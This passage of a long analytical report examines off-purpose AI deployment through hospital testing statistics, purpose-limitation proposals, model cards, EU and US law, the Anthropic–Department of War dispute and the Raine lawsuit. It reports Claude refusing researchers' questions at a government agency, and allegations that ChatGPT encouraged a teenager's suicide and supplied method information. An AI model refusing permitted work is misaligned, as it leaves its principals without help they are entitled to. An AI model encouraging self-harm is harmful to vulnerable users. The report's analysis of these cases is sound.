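With p at 1%, that chance is about 5%. The test therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 1%. It is good evidence against any higher rate but can't rule out a rate just below 1%. If the hospital and its sister sites produce 20,000 sheets a month, anywhere from zero to 200 of them could still contain a serious error, and the test can't show where in that range the real number falls.

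For a test with no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a close estimate of the upper bound:

| Clean drafts | Upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors possible in 20,000 sheets | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 200 | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 | 167 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 500 hours |

The last column assumes that each of the two clinicians spends five minutes on a draft. One serious error among the 300 drafts would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%, or more than 300 sheets a month. The calculation also assumes that the clinicians notice every serious error. If they miss a fifth of them, the upper bound is about 1.25% even when they find none in 300 drafts.

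### Whether the nurses catch the errors

Whether 200 bad drafts a month would be acceptable depends on how many the nurses would correct and how many serious errors their own sheets contain now. If d is the share of drafts with a serious error and c is the share of those errors that nurses catch, the tool does less harm than the current method when

d × (1 − c) < current error rate

Here are the results if the draft error rate is 1%, the highest that the 300-case test leaves open:

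| Errors nurses catch | Sheets with a serious error reaching patients each month |
|---|---|
| 30% | 140 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 80% | 40 |
| 90% | 20 |

If nurses writing by hand now make a serious error in 0.5% of sheets, 100 errors a month reach patients, and the tool is safer as long as nurses catch more than half of its errors. If their current rate is 0.2%, only 40 a month reach patients, and nurses would have to catch more than 80% of the tool's errors. Software with the same test results could therefore improve safety at one hospital group and reduce it at another, depending on how often nurses there already make errors.

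Neither number is likely to be in the hospital's records. To find the current rate, the clinicians could check old handwritten sheets along with the tool's drafts, without knowing which were which. To find the catch rate, the hospital could plant serious errors in 50 practice drafts, mix them with correct ones and give them all to nurses during ordinary shifts, while making sure that none reach patients.

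If the nurses catch 40 of the 50 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. With 200 bad drafts, between 22 and 66 would reach patients. That is good enough for the group where 100 errors get through now, but not for the group where 40 get through. The second group would need a better way of checking drafts or stronger evidence that the tool makes fewer errors. Both groups should be cautious about the result, because nurses who suspect a test may read more carefully than usual, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

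The staff test should also measure time. Nurses who catch 80% of errors by spending ten minutes on each draft may save no time if they could write the sheet themselves in eight.

Testing the software alone can't replace this step. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 doctors worked on cases with and without AI. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but they often left out good suggestions it made, and they still scored below many AI systems working alone. With discharge sheets, nurses might instead make a mediocre tool safe by correcting it well, but only a test with the nurses would show which happens.

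### Limits and a date for review

Even if the results are good, they cover only adults going home after routine surgery. The hospital should start by using the tool for those patients, leaving out groups that were rare in the sample, such as patients whose medicines changed during their stay. It would need separate tests before using the tool for children, in other languages or on other wards.

The hospital could then check 300 random sheets every month, after the nurses have edited them. Ten months without a serious error would bring the total to 3,000 sheets and lower the upper bound for such errors reaching patients to about 0.1%. The monthly results can be combined only if nothing important changes. If the seller replaces the language model, the earlier results came from a different tool, and the hospital has to start counting again. A serious incident or a new kind of patient should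 also prompt a review before the agreed date.

Schwartz and colleagues accept that such evaluations take more work than many teams can sustain alone, and argue for shared methods and tools. Hospitals that use the same version of a product could pool their checks of the drafts, although each would still have to find out how many errors its own nurses catch.

Most off-purpose uses need far less checking. Moëll and Sand Aronsson give the example of a department head who uses a language model to draft an email about a new scheduling policy. The department head knows the policy, can catch mistakes before sending the email, and can send a correction the next day if one gets through. A minute on the first three steps would show that a 300-case test isn't worth doing.

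## Does its design purpose settle whether a deployment is legitimate?

Suppose the dictation tool passes every test and the hospital starts using it to draft discharge sheets. A patient who learns that its developer built it for office letters might still say that the hospital has no right to use it on her. She would be making the *design-purpose argument*, that a deployment is legitimate only if it falls within the purpose the developer built the system for.

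Here, a deployment is legitimate if the organisation is entitled to go ahead with it, given what it owes the people affected. This is different from being legal, since a hospital could break no law and still wrong its patients by using a tool on them without knowing whether it works.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer shaped and tested the system for task X.
2. Doing well at X doesn't imply doing well at task Y.
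3. Anyone who exposes other people to an untested risk needs to justify it.
4. Therefore, it is illegitimate to deploy the system for Y.

Good evidence supports premise 2. GPT-3, for example, wrote fluent English but failed every problem in OpenAI's programming test. Premise 3 is a moral claim that few people would reject. A doctor may try an unfamiliar sleeping pill herself without justifying it to anyone, but she needs a reason to give it to a patient.

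Even so, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a use can need a justification and have one. The argument would also need the premise that nobody can justify using the system for Y, which is often false. The hospital could justify using the tool for discharge sheets by testing it with its nurses first.

The three premises support only the weaker conclusion that whoever deploys the system for Y has the burden of proof. The hospital would then have to keep its diagnosis button off until somebody has tested it. If critics had to prove harm first, the hospital could leave the button on for years without anyone knowing how often it was wrong. Putting the burden on the hospital seems fairer, since the hospital controls the records and chose to take the risk, while a patient sees only her own diagnosis.

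The burden comes from the lack of testing and not from the change of purpose. A company that builds a diagnostic tool and sells it untested has to justify the risk just as much as the hospital does. But a system's purpose can still affect how likely it is to work. Suppose that 80% of the tools built for a task are good enough, compared with 40% of tools built for something else, and that a good tool passes a certain test 95% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time. These invented figures give the following chances that a tool is good enough:

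| Evidence | Built for the task | Built for something else |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 80% | 40% |
| Passed one test | 98.7% | 92.7% |
| Passed two independent tests | 99.9% | 99.6% |

Knowing the purpose makes a large difference before any test, but hardly any after two. Real tests are rarely fully independent, since the same team may overlook the same problem twice, so knowing the purpose would stay somewhat useful for longer than the table shows.

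### Consent and authority

The patient might accept that the tool works and object on other grounds. Perhaps the seller trained it on recordings that patients had allowed only for their doctors' notes. Or perhaps the hospital's review committee approved the tool for dictation, and a department head switched on the other functions without asking. People could express any of these objections by saying "that's not what it's for", but each needs a different answer.

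| Version | Objection to using the system for Y | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Nobody has shown that it does Y well enough | A good test on Y |
| Consent | People gave their data for X | Agreement from those people |
| Authority | The institution approved only X | A decision by whoever has the power to approve Y |

The committee's approval matters even when the tool is accurate. The committee may have considered who bears the consequences of mistakes, or whether staff have time to check drafts. A department head who ignores its decision takes those questions away from the people responsible for them. The committee can resolve this objection by approving the new use, but its approval wouldn't show that the tool works. Similarly, Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider COMPAS scores without establishing how accurate the scores were in Wisconsin.

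### Purpose limitation for models

*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, by the philosopher Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Ruschemeier, gives the most developed version of the consent argument. They imagine researchers at a public university hospital who want to diagnose psychiatric conditions from speech. Patients volunteer recordings and medical records, which the researchers anonymise. The model trained on this data can detect signs of depression or anxiety in anyone's voice.

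The hospital then sells the model to an insurance company, which runs it on calls to its hotline and charges people more if they sound depressed. The insurer might build the model into a larger one that never displays a diagnosis. On their project page, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also give the example of a company that uses the same kind of model to evaluate job interviews.

European data protection law already has a principle of purpose limitation, which restricts what organisations may do with personal data after collecting it. But the law doesn't cover anonymous data, and a trained model can count as anonymous because it consists of numerical weights and not patients' records. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore propose two further rules:

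- People may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which somebody collected its training data.
- Anyone who trains a model on a dataset must be able to prove why its collectors gathered it, and must keep the training and use of the model within those purposes.

The first rule would stop the hospital from selling its model to the insurer. The second would stop the insurer from training its own model on anonymised recordings supplied by the hospital. The voice detector is hypothetical, but according to the paper, UK Biobank, which holds health data from volunteers, has shared anonymised datasets with insurance companies.

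Under the proposal, developers would also have to consider harmful uses they don't intend. If they found a high-risk one, they would register the model with a public authority. That authority could refuse to let them publish the model for anyone to download, or could require *hosted access*, in which outsiders send queries to a model that stays under the developer's control. Everyone who later used or modified the model would have to keep to its stated purpose.

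Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give three ethical reasons for these rules. The first is trust. Patients who volunteered to improve psychiatry didn't expect to help an insurer, and others may refuse to take part in research if this happens. The second is power. Whoever has the model can infer something intimate about almost anyone whose voice they can record, and applicants can't easily resist, because refusing to be assessed may mean losing the job or the policy. The third is the privacy of people who never gave any data. An applicant who has told nobody about her depression may find that an employer has guessed it with a model built from strangers' recordings.

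None of these reasons depends on the detector making mistakes. Suppose an employer uses it on 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 have depression, and then buys a better version:

| Detector | People with depression flagged | Other people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 of 100 | 90 of 900 |
| Improved | 95 of 100 | 18 of 900 |

The improved detector is clearly more accurate, and it wrongly flags far fewer applicants without depression. But it also exposes 25 more people who have the condition. Making the test reliable would therefore strengthen the privacy objection.

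However, the three reasons don't equally support limiting models to their original purpose. Suppose an employer pays volunteers to record their voices and tells them it will use the recordings to screen job applicants. A detector trained on these recordings would satisfy both rules. It wouldn't betray the volunteers' trust, but applicants would lose just as much privacy as before, and the employer would have just as much power over them. To protect applicants, a government would have to restrict the use itself, whatever the model's history.

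Purpose limitation could still help in practice. Few psychiatric patients would volunteer their records to help employers avoid hiring people like them, so a company that could not reuse a hospital's model might never get a similar model.

The rules might also block good uses. A crisis helpline might want the detector to alert staff to callers who need urgent help. Whether the rules allowed this would depend on how broadly the researchers had described their purpose. "Medical care", an example from Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, might cover the helpline, but "improving diagnosis at this hospital" would not. The paper's definitions require the new use to follow the original purpose, but elsewhere it requires only that the two be compatible, which could allow much more. The helpline couldn't ask the volunteers for permission, because nobody can identify them once their data are anonymous.

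### Who decides what an artefact is for

All versions of the argument assume that somebody can say what a system is for. In *Produced to Use*, the philosophers Houkes and Vermaas (2009) connect this to a *use plan*, a series of actions taken with an object to reach a goal. To make coffee, for example, someone fills the pot with water and the filter with grounds. Designers mainly construct such plans and communicate them to users. Sometimes they also describe a new object to go with the plan, but a person can design a new plan for an existing object.

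On their account, someone is justified in calling an ability of an object its function, relative to a plan, if four conditions hold:

- The person believes that the object has the ability.
- They believe that the plan works partly because of it.
- They can justify both beliefs.
- They designed the plan and passed it on with these beliefs, or they learned both from its designer.

The hospital communicates a new use plan when it adds a diagnosis button and tells doctors how to use it. That makes it a designer in this sense, even though it wrote none of the model's code. But without test results, it can't justify its belief that the plan works, so it isn't yet entitled to call diagnosis one of the tool's functions.

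Houkes and Vermaas also separate rational use from proper use. A use is *rational* if the plan is a sensible way to reach its goal. It is *proper* if it follows a plan that society has institutionalised, usually because recognised designers made and communicated it. A use can have either quality without the other:

| | Proper use | Improper use |
|---|---|---|
| Plan works | Dictating an office letter | Opening a paint tin with a screwdriver |
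| Plan fails | Finding the sickest patients by predicted cost | Taking diagnoses from an unsuitable dictation tool |

Calling a use improper means that the user has departed from a socially privileged plan that comes with responsibilities, not that the use is foolish. If a screwdriver breaks while someone is driving a screw, the buyer can reasonably complain to the maker, but the complaint is weaker if it breaks while someone is opening a paint tin. It matters when a use becomes improper because the person who changes the plan may have to take over responsibilities that the designer had.

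Other philosophers give users more say. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) summarises the main positions. Some philosophers hold that designers' intentions determine an artefact's function, others that users' practices and goals do, and others that its history of selection and use does. On the last two views, an improvised use can become a function once it is well established.

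Aspirin seems to support the view that widespread use can give something a new function. Houkes and Vermaas note that companies now make and market it both as a painkiller, taken occasionally in higher doses, and as protection against heart problems, taken daily in lower ones. It would be odd to insist that only pain relief is its real purpose. But Houkes and Vermaas's own account can also explain the example, since somebody designed and communicated the plan for daily use. The two views differ mainly on whether a new function needs someone to set out and justify a plan or whether widespread use is enough.

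An AI system may have several purposes at once. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) describes AI systems as artefacts whose makers give them ends and whose users sustain those ends. The ends can differ between levels, and they can conflict. For example, the firm behind a language model may want it to assist with any text, a dictation company using the model may want tidy letters, and a hospital using its product may want diagnoses.

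Even if we settled what the tool's functions are, the patient would still need to know whether its diagnoses were accurate. If every hospital in the country took diagnoses from the tool for ten years, diagnosis might well become one of its functions. But doctors might still be relying on a tool that was often wrong. Established use doesn't create consent either. If insurers had been scoring callers' voices for a decade, the volunteers still wouldn't have agreed to that use.

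### Four objections

The first objection to calling all off-purpose deployment illegitimate is that many useful inventions began as off-purpose uses. If people had kept to the original purpose, aspirin would still be only a painkiller, and nobody would have turned language models into programming tools. The objection is serious because almost everyone now accepts these uses.

A defender could reply that discovering a use is different from deploying it. The burden of proof allows experiments like the ones OpenAI's researchers could run, without putting anyone at risk, to find out that GPT-3 wrote simple programs. It would also have applied to the ideas that failed, and because nobody remembers those, the list of successes looks more impressive than it should.

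Requiring evidence will delay or prevent some good uses if a small clinic can't afford to test them. That is a reason to ask for evidence in proportion to the possible harm and to start with a small trial, but not to let people try risky uses on others without evidence.

General-purpose models create a different difficulty because it is unclear what their purpose is. Houkes and Vermaas observed in 2009 that phones with many functions seemed to belong either to many definite use plans or to no clear one. A language model is a more extreme case. Under the design-purpose argument, using it for diagnosis is legitimate without a test if its purpose is "any task involving text", but almost everything people do with it is illegitimate if its purpose is only to predict the next word.

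Purpose limitation for models has the same problem, because people wrote the text on the web for countless reasons. If the writers' purposes count, a model trained on that text may have hardly any permitted uses. If the purpose of the company that copied the text counts instead, the company can say it was collecting text to train a general model.

The usual reply is to look for the purpose in the deployed product. A hospital that labels a button "Diagnose" has given the system a definite purpose, even if the underlying model has none. This approach is sensible and tells the hospital what to test, but it means the original design no longer sets the limits. The hospital can change the purpose by changing the label, so the limits have to come from the evidence or from somebody with authority over the hospital.

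A system can also do harm while doing exactly what its developer built it to do. The health-cost algorithm passed over sick patients while performing its stated task, and the criticisms in "Against Predictive Optimization" apply to systems used as their developers intended. An employer's purpose-built depression detector would be another example.

According to the design-purpose argument, a deployment is legitimate only if it stays within the system's design purpose. These cases don't refute that argument, because a defender can accept that legitimacy has other conditions too, such as fairness. But the cases do show that an organisation proves little by saying it used a system as intended. Together with the useful inventions, they suggest that being within a system's design purpose is neither necessary nor sufficient for legitimacy.

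The last objection is that if a deployment is legitimate only within the designer's purpose, a company has the power to decide what its customers may do simply by describing its product. The company may know little about a customer's circumstances, and it may have its own reasons for a narrow description, such as avoiding liability or selling a second product. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier are also wary of letting companies define a system's purpose, because a company could state a harmless one to escape stricter rules. They want a public authority to decide the purpose instead.

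Designers know things that users don't, such as what data they used and which tests the system failed. So if they warn against using a tool for diagnosis, a doctor should take the warning seriously. But the warning matters because of the information in it, and better evidence from her own hospital could outweigh it. A seller may also put a restriction in a contract, which binds the buyer because the buyer agreed to it.

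The objection is also weaker when a user puts other people at risk. Someone who asks a chatbot for a diet plan can reasonably say that it is none of the developer's business, but a hospital that takes diagnoses from the same chatbot can't say this to its patients. Those patients need someone who can limit what the hospital does, though not necessarily the designer.

### The comparison with off-label prescribing

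The long-established medical practice of *off-label* prescribing resembles using AI systems beyond their design purpose. Before a company can sell a medicine, a regulator usually approves it for particular conditions, doses and groups of patients. In many countries, doctors may then prescribe it outside that approval. Children, for example, often receive medicines that companies tested mainly on adults.

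This is good evidence against the strong design-purpose argument. Few people think a paediatrician acts illegitimately just because the manufacturer never ran a trial in children, especially if every alternative is also off-label. But the paediatrician still needs a reason, such as published studies or long experience with the medicine, which fits the burden-of-proof version well.

The comparison is less reassuring for the hospital's diagnosis button. An approved medicine has been through trials in people, and much of what doctors know about its side effects carries over to another condition if the dose and the patients are similar. A good record at dictation doesn't carry over to diagnosis in the same way. A regulator also may not have examined the tool at all, since its stated purpose may be just a line on the seller's website.

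The decisions also differ in who makes them and for whom. A paediatrician chooses a medicine for one child, can explain the choice to the parents and can stop the treatment if it goes badly. An IT department that switches on a diagnosis button chooses for thousands of patients it will never meet. Job applicants may not know that an employer is analysing their voices, and so may have no chance to refuse.

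A medicine also stays the same over time, so doctors can keep using what they have learned from prescribing it off label, whereas an update to an AI tool can make what its users have learned out of date.

The comparison with off-label prescribing works best when a professional uses a stable, well-studied tool for one informed person at a time and watches the result. A doctor who asks a familiar model for a second opinion, tells the patient and checks the answer comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but automated scoring of everyone who applies for a job or an insurance policy does not.

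### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, became public in early 2026. Anthropic had supplied the department with its AI model Claude, and the two sides disagreed about which uses were permitted. Neither relied mainly on what Claude was designed for.

In a strategy memo of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) said it must use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The department ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days. It also argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, where AI systems don't fully behave as their developers or users intend.

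On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He said the department already used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things, and he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he refused to permit Claude's use for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved, and said Anthropic's contracts had never included either use.

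Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reports. According to Common Dreams, he also called the claim that the department wanted these things "fake". Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggests that the Pentagon and Anthropic may have meant different things by "autonomous" and "surveillance". An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the Pentagon's proposed compromise contained wording that would let the department disregard the safeguards whenever it liked.

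Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but he objected to them because current systems were not reliable enough. He also said that the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on improving them. Better evidence of reliability could therefore change his conclusion, at least if proper oversight came with it.

On the burden-of-proof version, anyone who wants to deploy such a weapon has to show that it works well enough, because soldiers and civilians bear the risk. The fact that a use is lawful doesn't show this. The memo's argument about speed is the kind of justification premise 3 requires, but it is very general and includes no evidence of how well a model chooses targets. Amodei's statement gives no error rates either. The burden of proof also doesn't settle who should judge the evidence. The department answers to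 elected politicians and can run its own secret tests, while Anthropic knows more about how it trained the model.

His objection to domestic surveillance is mainly about democratic values, so a better model would make the problem worse, as with the depression detector. His example was records of people's movements and web browsing, which the government can buy without a warrant. AI could combine such records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. This objection is close to the consent argument, because people who let an app record their location didn't do so to help the government watch them. But Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rules wouldn't prevent such surveillance, since they restrict the data used to train a model, not the data a user later puts into it.

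Parnell and Amodei also disagreed about the law. If the law already bans everything that Anthropic means by mass surveillance, "any lawful use" excludes it, and the company's extra condition would have added little to the department's restrictions. If some such surveillance is legal because the law hasn't caught up, as Amodei argued, the department's wording would have allowed surveillance he wanted to rule out.

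The department also resisted because it didn't want a supplier's terms to limit its operations. In November, Under Secretary Emil Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of the news. He argued that a department whose suppliers make weapons can't depend on such a product. His description of the terms conflicts with Amodei's account of only two exceptions, and it is hard to tell who is right without the wording of the contracts.

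Anthropic's right to refuse doesn't depend on the design-purpose argument. Claude is a general-purpose model, and the company was willing to let the military use it for many tasks. Anthropic was acting as a seller when it declined to supply Claude for certain uses, and Amodei acknowledged that the department could choose another contractor. If the dispute had ended there, each side would have made a decision within its own authority.

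On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order called the record behind these actions "slim". The court ruled for Anthropic in August. It found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

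In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, reading the law behind it as not requiring a hostile motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. The court found it reasonable for the department to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer add that Anthropic later resolved the model's refusals.

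The department had its own reliability argument. A commander who needs an answer immediately can't rely on a model that declines the request, even if its developer trained it to decline. That is a good reason to test for refusals before depending on the model, or to buy a different one, but a weaker reason to exclude the company from the whole supply chain. However, the court accepted that the department had no less restrictive option, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

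Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the full court on 18 November to reject the request. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

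## How do developers' documents and the law treat use outside the stated purpose?

Anthropic and the Defense Department could argue about permitted uses because they had negotiated contracts. Most people who use an AI model instead get a document that the developer wrote alone, such as a model card, a usage policy or the small print under a chat window. Regulators and courts then have to decide how much weight to give the purpose stated in that document.

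### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a record of one or two pages with every model they release. Much of the card covers how well the model performs for different groups of people and in different conditions. A section called "Intended Use" has three parts, which an honest card for the hospital's dictation tool might fill in like this:

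| Part of the card | Entry for the dictation tool |
|---|---|
| Primary intended uses | Turning dictated English letters and memos into text |
| Primary intended users | Office staff who check their own letters |
| Out-of-scope uses | Clinical notes, summaries and diagnoses |

Warning labels on food and toys inspired the third part. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to list uses that people might easily try, and to recommend a better model where possible. One of their examples is a warning not to use a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens. That is a good warning because a user can tell at once whether a text is too short. But under the proposal, developers can define the intended uses as broadly or narrowly as they like, with no outside check.

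For *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) collected 2,347 documents from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. They analysed 265 that discussed ethics, and about 27% of these listed out-of-scope uses. The share among all model documents is probably lower, since the team excluded documents that didn't discuss ethics.

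About half of the out-of-scope statements concerned critical tasks. For example, the developer of a model that guesses personality from text warned against using it for decisions about employment, education or legal matters. Nearly a third concerned deployment conditions. The model card for Falcon-180B, a large language model, excludes production use without an adequate risk assessment, which leaves the buyer to decide what is adequate. A third of the suggestions for reducing risk were similarly general, and many projects shared identical passages about ethics.

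Gao and colleagues studied the documents and not their readers, so their results can't show whether an out-of-scope statement changes what anyone does. A useful test case is OpenAI's CLIP, a 2021 model that measures how well a caption fits an image. In its model card, OpenAI put every deployed use out of scope, commercial or not, because CLIP's performance varied with the set of labels and each task needed its own tests. The next year, Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator that used part of CLIP to interpret prompts. OpenAI had published CLIP's code under a licence that allows commercial use, even though it advised against such use in the model card.

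The Stable Diffusion case shows that a model card can't stop a deployment by itself. The card may still have had some effect, because some developers may have read it and chosen another model, and nobody counts them. Stable Diffusion's makers also weren't using CLIP to sort images into labelled categories, the use that most worried OpenAI.

OpenAI also excluded surveillance and face recognition, however well CLIP performed at them. For other tasks, thorough testing would address the reason for OpenAI's general restriction.

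### Usage policies and small print

A usage policy has more force than a model card because the developer can close the account of someone who breaks it. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 allowed businesses to offer such advice to consumers, but required a qualified professional to review it and the business to disclose its use of AI.

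Both companies relied on a professional to catch errors. That suits a law firm or a clinic, but someone who asks a chatbot about his palpitations has no professional to review the answer. A rule that the product doesn't enforce gives him little protection, though the company may still cite it if he is harmed.

Companies' disclaimers often conflict with their advertising. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell contrast companies' descriptions of their chatbots with their disclaimers. In 2023, Microsoft compared its Bing chatbot to a research assistant and promised users "an actual answer", but elsewhere told them to double-check the facts before making decisions. Google offered a feature for checking Gemini's answers, but warned that this feature could also make mistakes.

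Wachter and colleagues describe such notices as easy to miss. A notice that appears under every answer also can't show a user which answers to check.

### The EU AI Act

In the European Union, the stated purpose helps determine who has to prove that a system is safe. Article 3 of the AI Act defines *intended purpose* as the use a system's provider intends, as specified in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside that purpose that may result from reasonably predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. It doesn't require bad intent or a bad result.

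The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. A high-risk system must be assessed before release, monitored afterwards, and assessed again if someone makes a "substantial modification" (Ferrario 2026, *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*).

Suppose a furniture company receives 400 applications for a job as a warehouse manager, and a recruiter pastes them into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking. Working out who owes what under the Act takes four steps:

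1. The Act lists systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk, so this use falls into that category.
2. If the chatbot's seller advertised it for screening applicants, the seller is the provider of a high-risk system. The furniture company is a *deployer*, with lighter duties such as following the instructions and assigning a competent person to oversee the system.
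3. If the seller offered only a general assistant, Article 25 becomes relevant. Anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The furniture company would have to manage the risks, document the system, show that it is accurate enough and complete the assessment.
4. The seller would normally have to cooperate and share the information the company needs. But if it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its chatbot into a high-risk system, it would not have to hand over its documentation.

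Article 25 puts the burden of proof on the organisation that chose the new use, which seems fair, since the seller may not know that the furniture company exists. But the fourth step can leave that company responsible for documenting a model it can't inspect, so in practice it should probably buy a recruitment product or have someone read the applications. The seller's exclusion of this use protects applicants if companies respond like this, but it mainly protects the seller if recruiters go on pasting in applications unnoticed.

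The third step is also open to dispute. The company could argue that by typing a request, the recruiter merely used the chatbot and did not change its purpose. If that argument succeeded, nobody would have a provider's duties for the ranking. Article 25 expressly covers general-purpose systems, which counts against the argument, but a court may have to settle the question.

The duty to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse has a similar gap. It applies to providers of high-risk systems, and a seller that excludes every high-risk use may not count as one, even if it could easily foresee that recruiters would ignore the exclusion.

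None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU's 2026 Omnibus law postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Ferrario wants providers to describe intended purposes precisely enough to test. "Supports recruitment" is too vague, but a provider could test whether a system "ranks English applications for warehouse jobs by relevant experience, with a recruiter reading every application". Precision would also help when a system changes. In Ferrario's example, a company retrains a hospital triage system overnight while the hospital's own engineers modify it separately. The company insists it is the same system, and many clinicians disagree. A precise purpose would give them something to check the system against. But a more precise purpose also excludes more uses,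 so someone else takes on the provider's duties more often.

### Medical devices in the United States

American device law also starts from the seller's intention. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software can be a medical device if its seller intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers that intention largely from the seller's claims, though the product's design and distribution can also count. In 2016, Congress exempted some software for health professionals, as long as they can review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients.

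This approach works reasonably well for a machine with a single purpose. But a company that sells a language model for diagnosing heart disease may need FDA authorisation, while another company can offer the same model as a general assistant without it. Users may ask both products the same questions and get the same answers.

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested for this gap in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. The FDA had not authorised any language model as a device for supporting clinical decisions. The researchers tried to get two popular models to give advice that would count as a device's output, and both readily did across a range of scenarios.

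The study shows that a model's legal status doesn't limit what it will do. It doesn't show that the advice was harmful, or how often ordinary users receive such advice, since the researchers set out to obtain it.

The FDA could treat every general chatbot as a medical device, but it would then have to assess a product that also has many non-medical uses, and reassess it after major updates. It could instead act only when a company promotes medical use. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment informs users, and probably also helps keep the product outside the device rules. The focus on claims may discourage testing, because a company that publishes evidence of how well its chatbot diagnoses illness comes closer to claiming that the chatbot is for diagnosis.

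### Misuse as a defence in the Raine case

PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny* describes how Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for homework help in September 2024 and later confided in it. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him information about methods.

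OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The company pointed out that its terms forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and that users agree not to rely on its output as their only source of facts. It also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts from the age of 11 and had asked people in his life for help without success.

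The words in OpenAI's list have different meanings. A use is unauthorised if it breaks the terms, unintended if it falls outside the company's purpose, and unforeseeable if the company could not reasonably have expected it. A teenager's conversation about suicide could be unauthorised and unintended but easy to foresee. Foreseeability matters because American product law generally doesn't excuse a maker for foreseeable misuse of its product, although the user's share of the fault may reduce the damages.

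The Raines' lawyers therefore focus on what OpenAI could foresee. They called the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and alleged that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged Adam mentioning suicide more than 200 times, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

Their *First Amended Complaint* also quotes OpenAI's instructions to its models. The 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that encouraged or depicted self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, its rulebook for model behavior. On mental health topics, the Model Spec instructed ChatGPT to give users space to feel heard, to provide crisis resources and not to end the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care.

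The lawyers allege that OpenAI made these changes to keep people talking. Safety concerns could also justify the changes, since a flat refusal might leave someone in a crisis feeling more alone. Whatever the motive, a company that writes instructions for conversations with suicidal users can hardly call such conversations unforeseeable.

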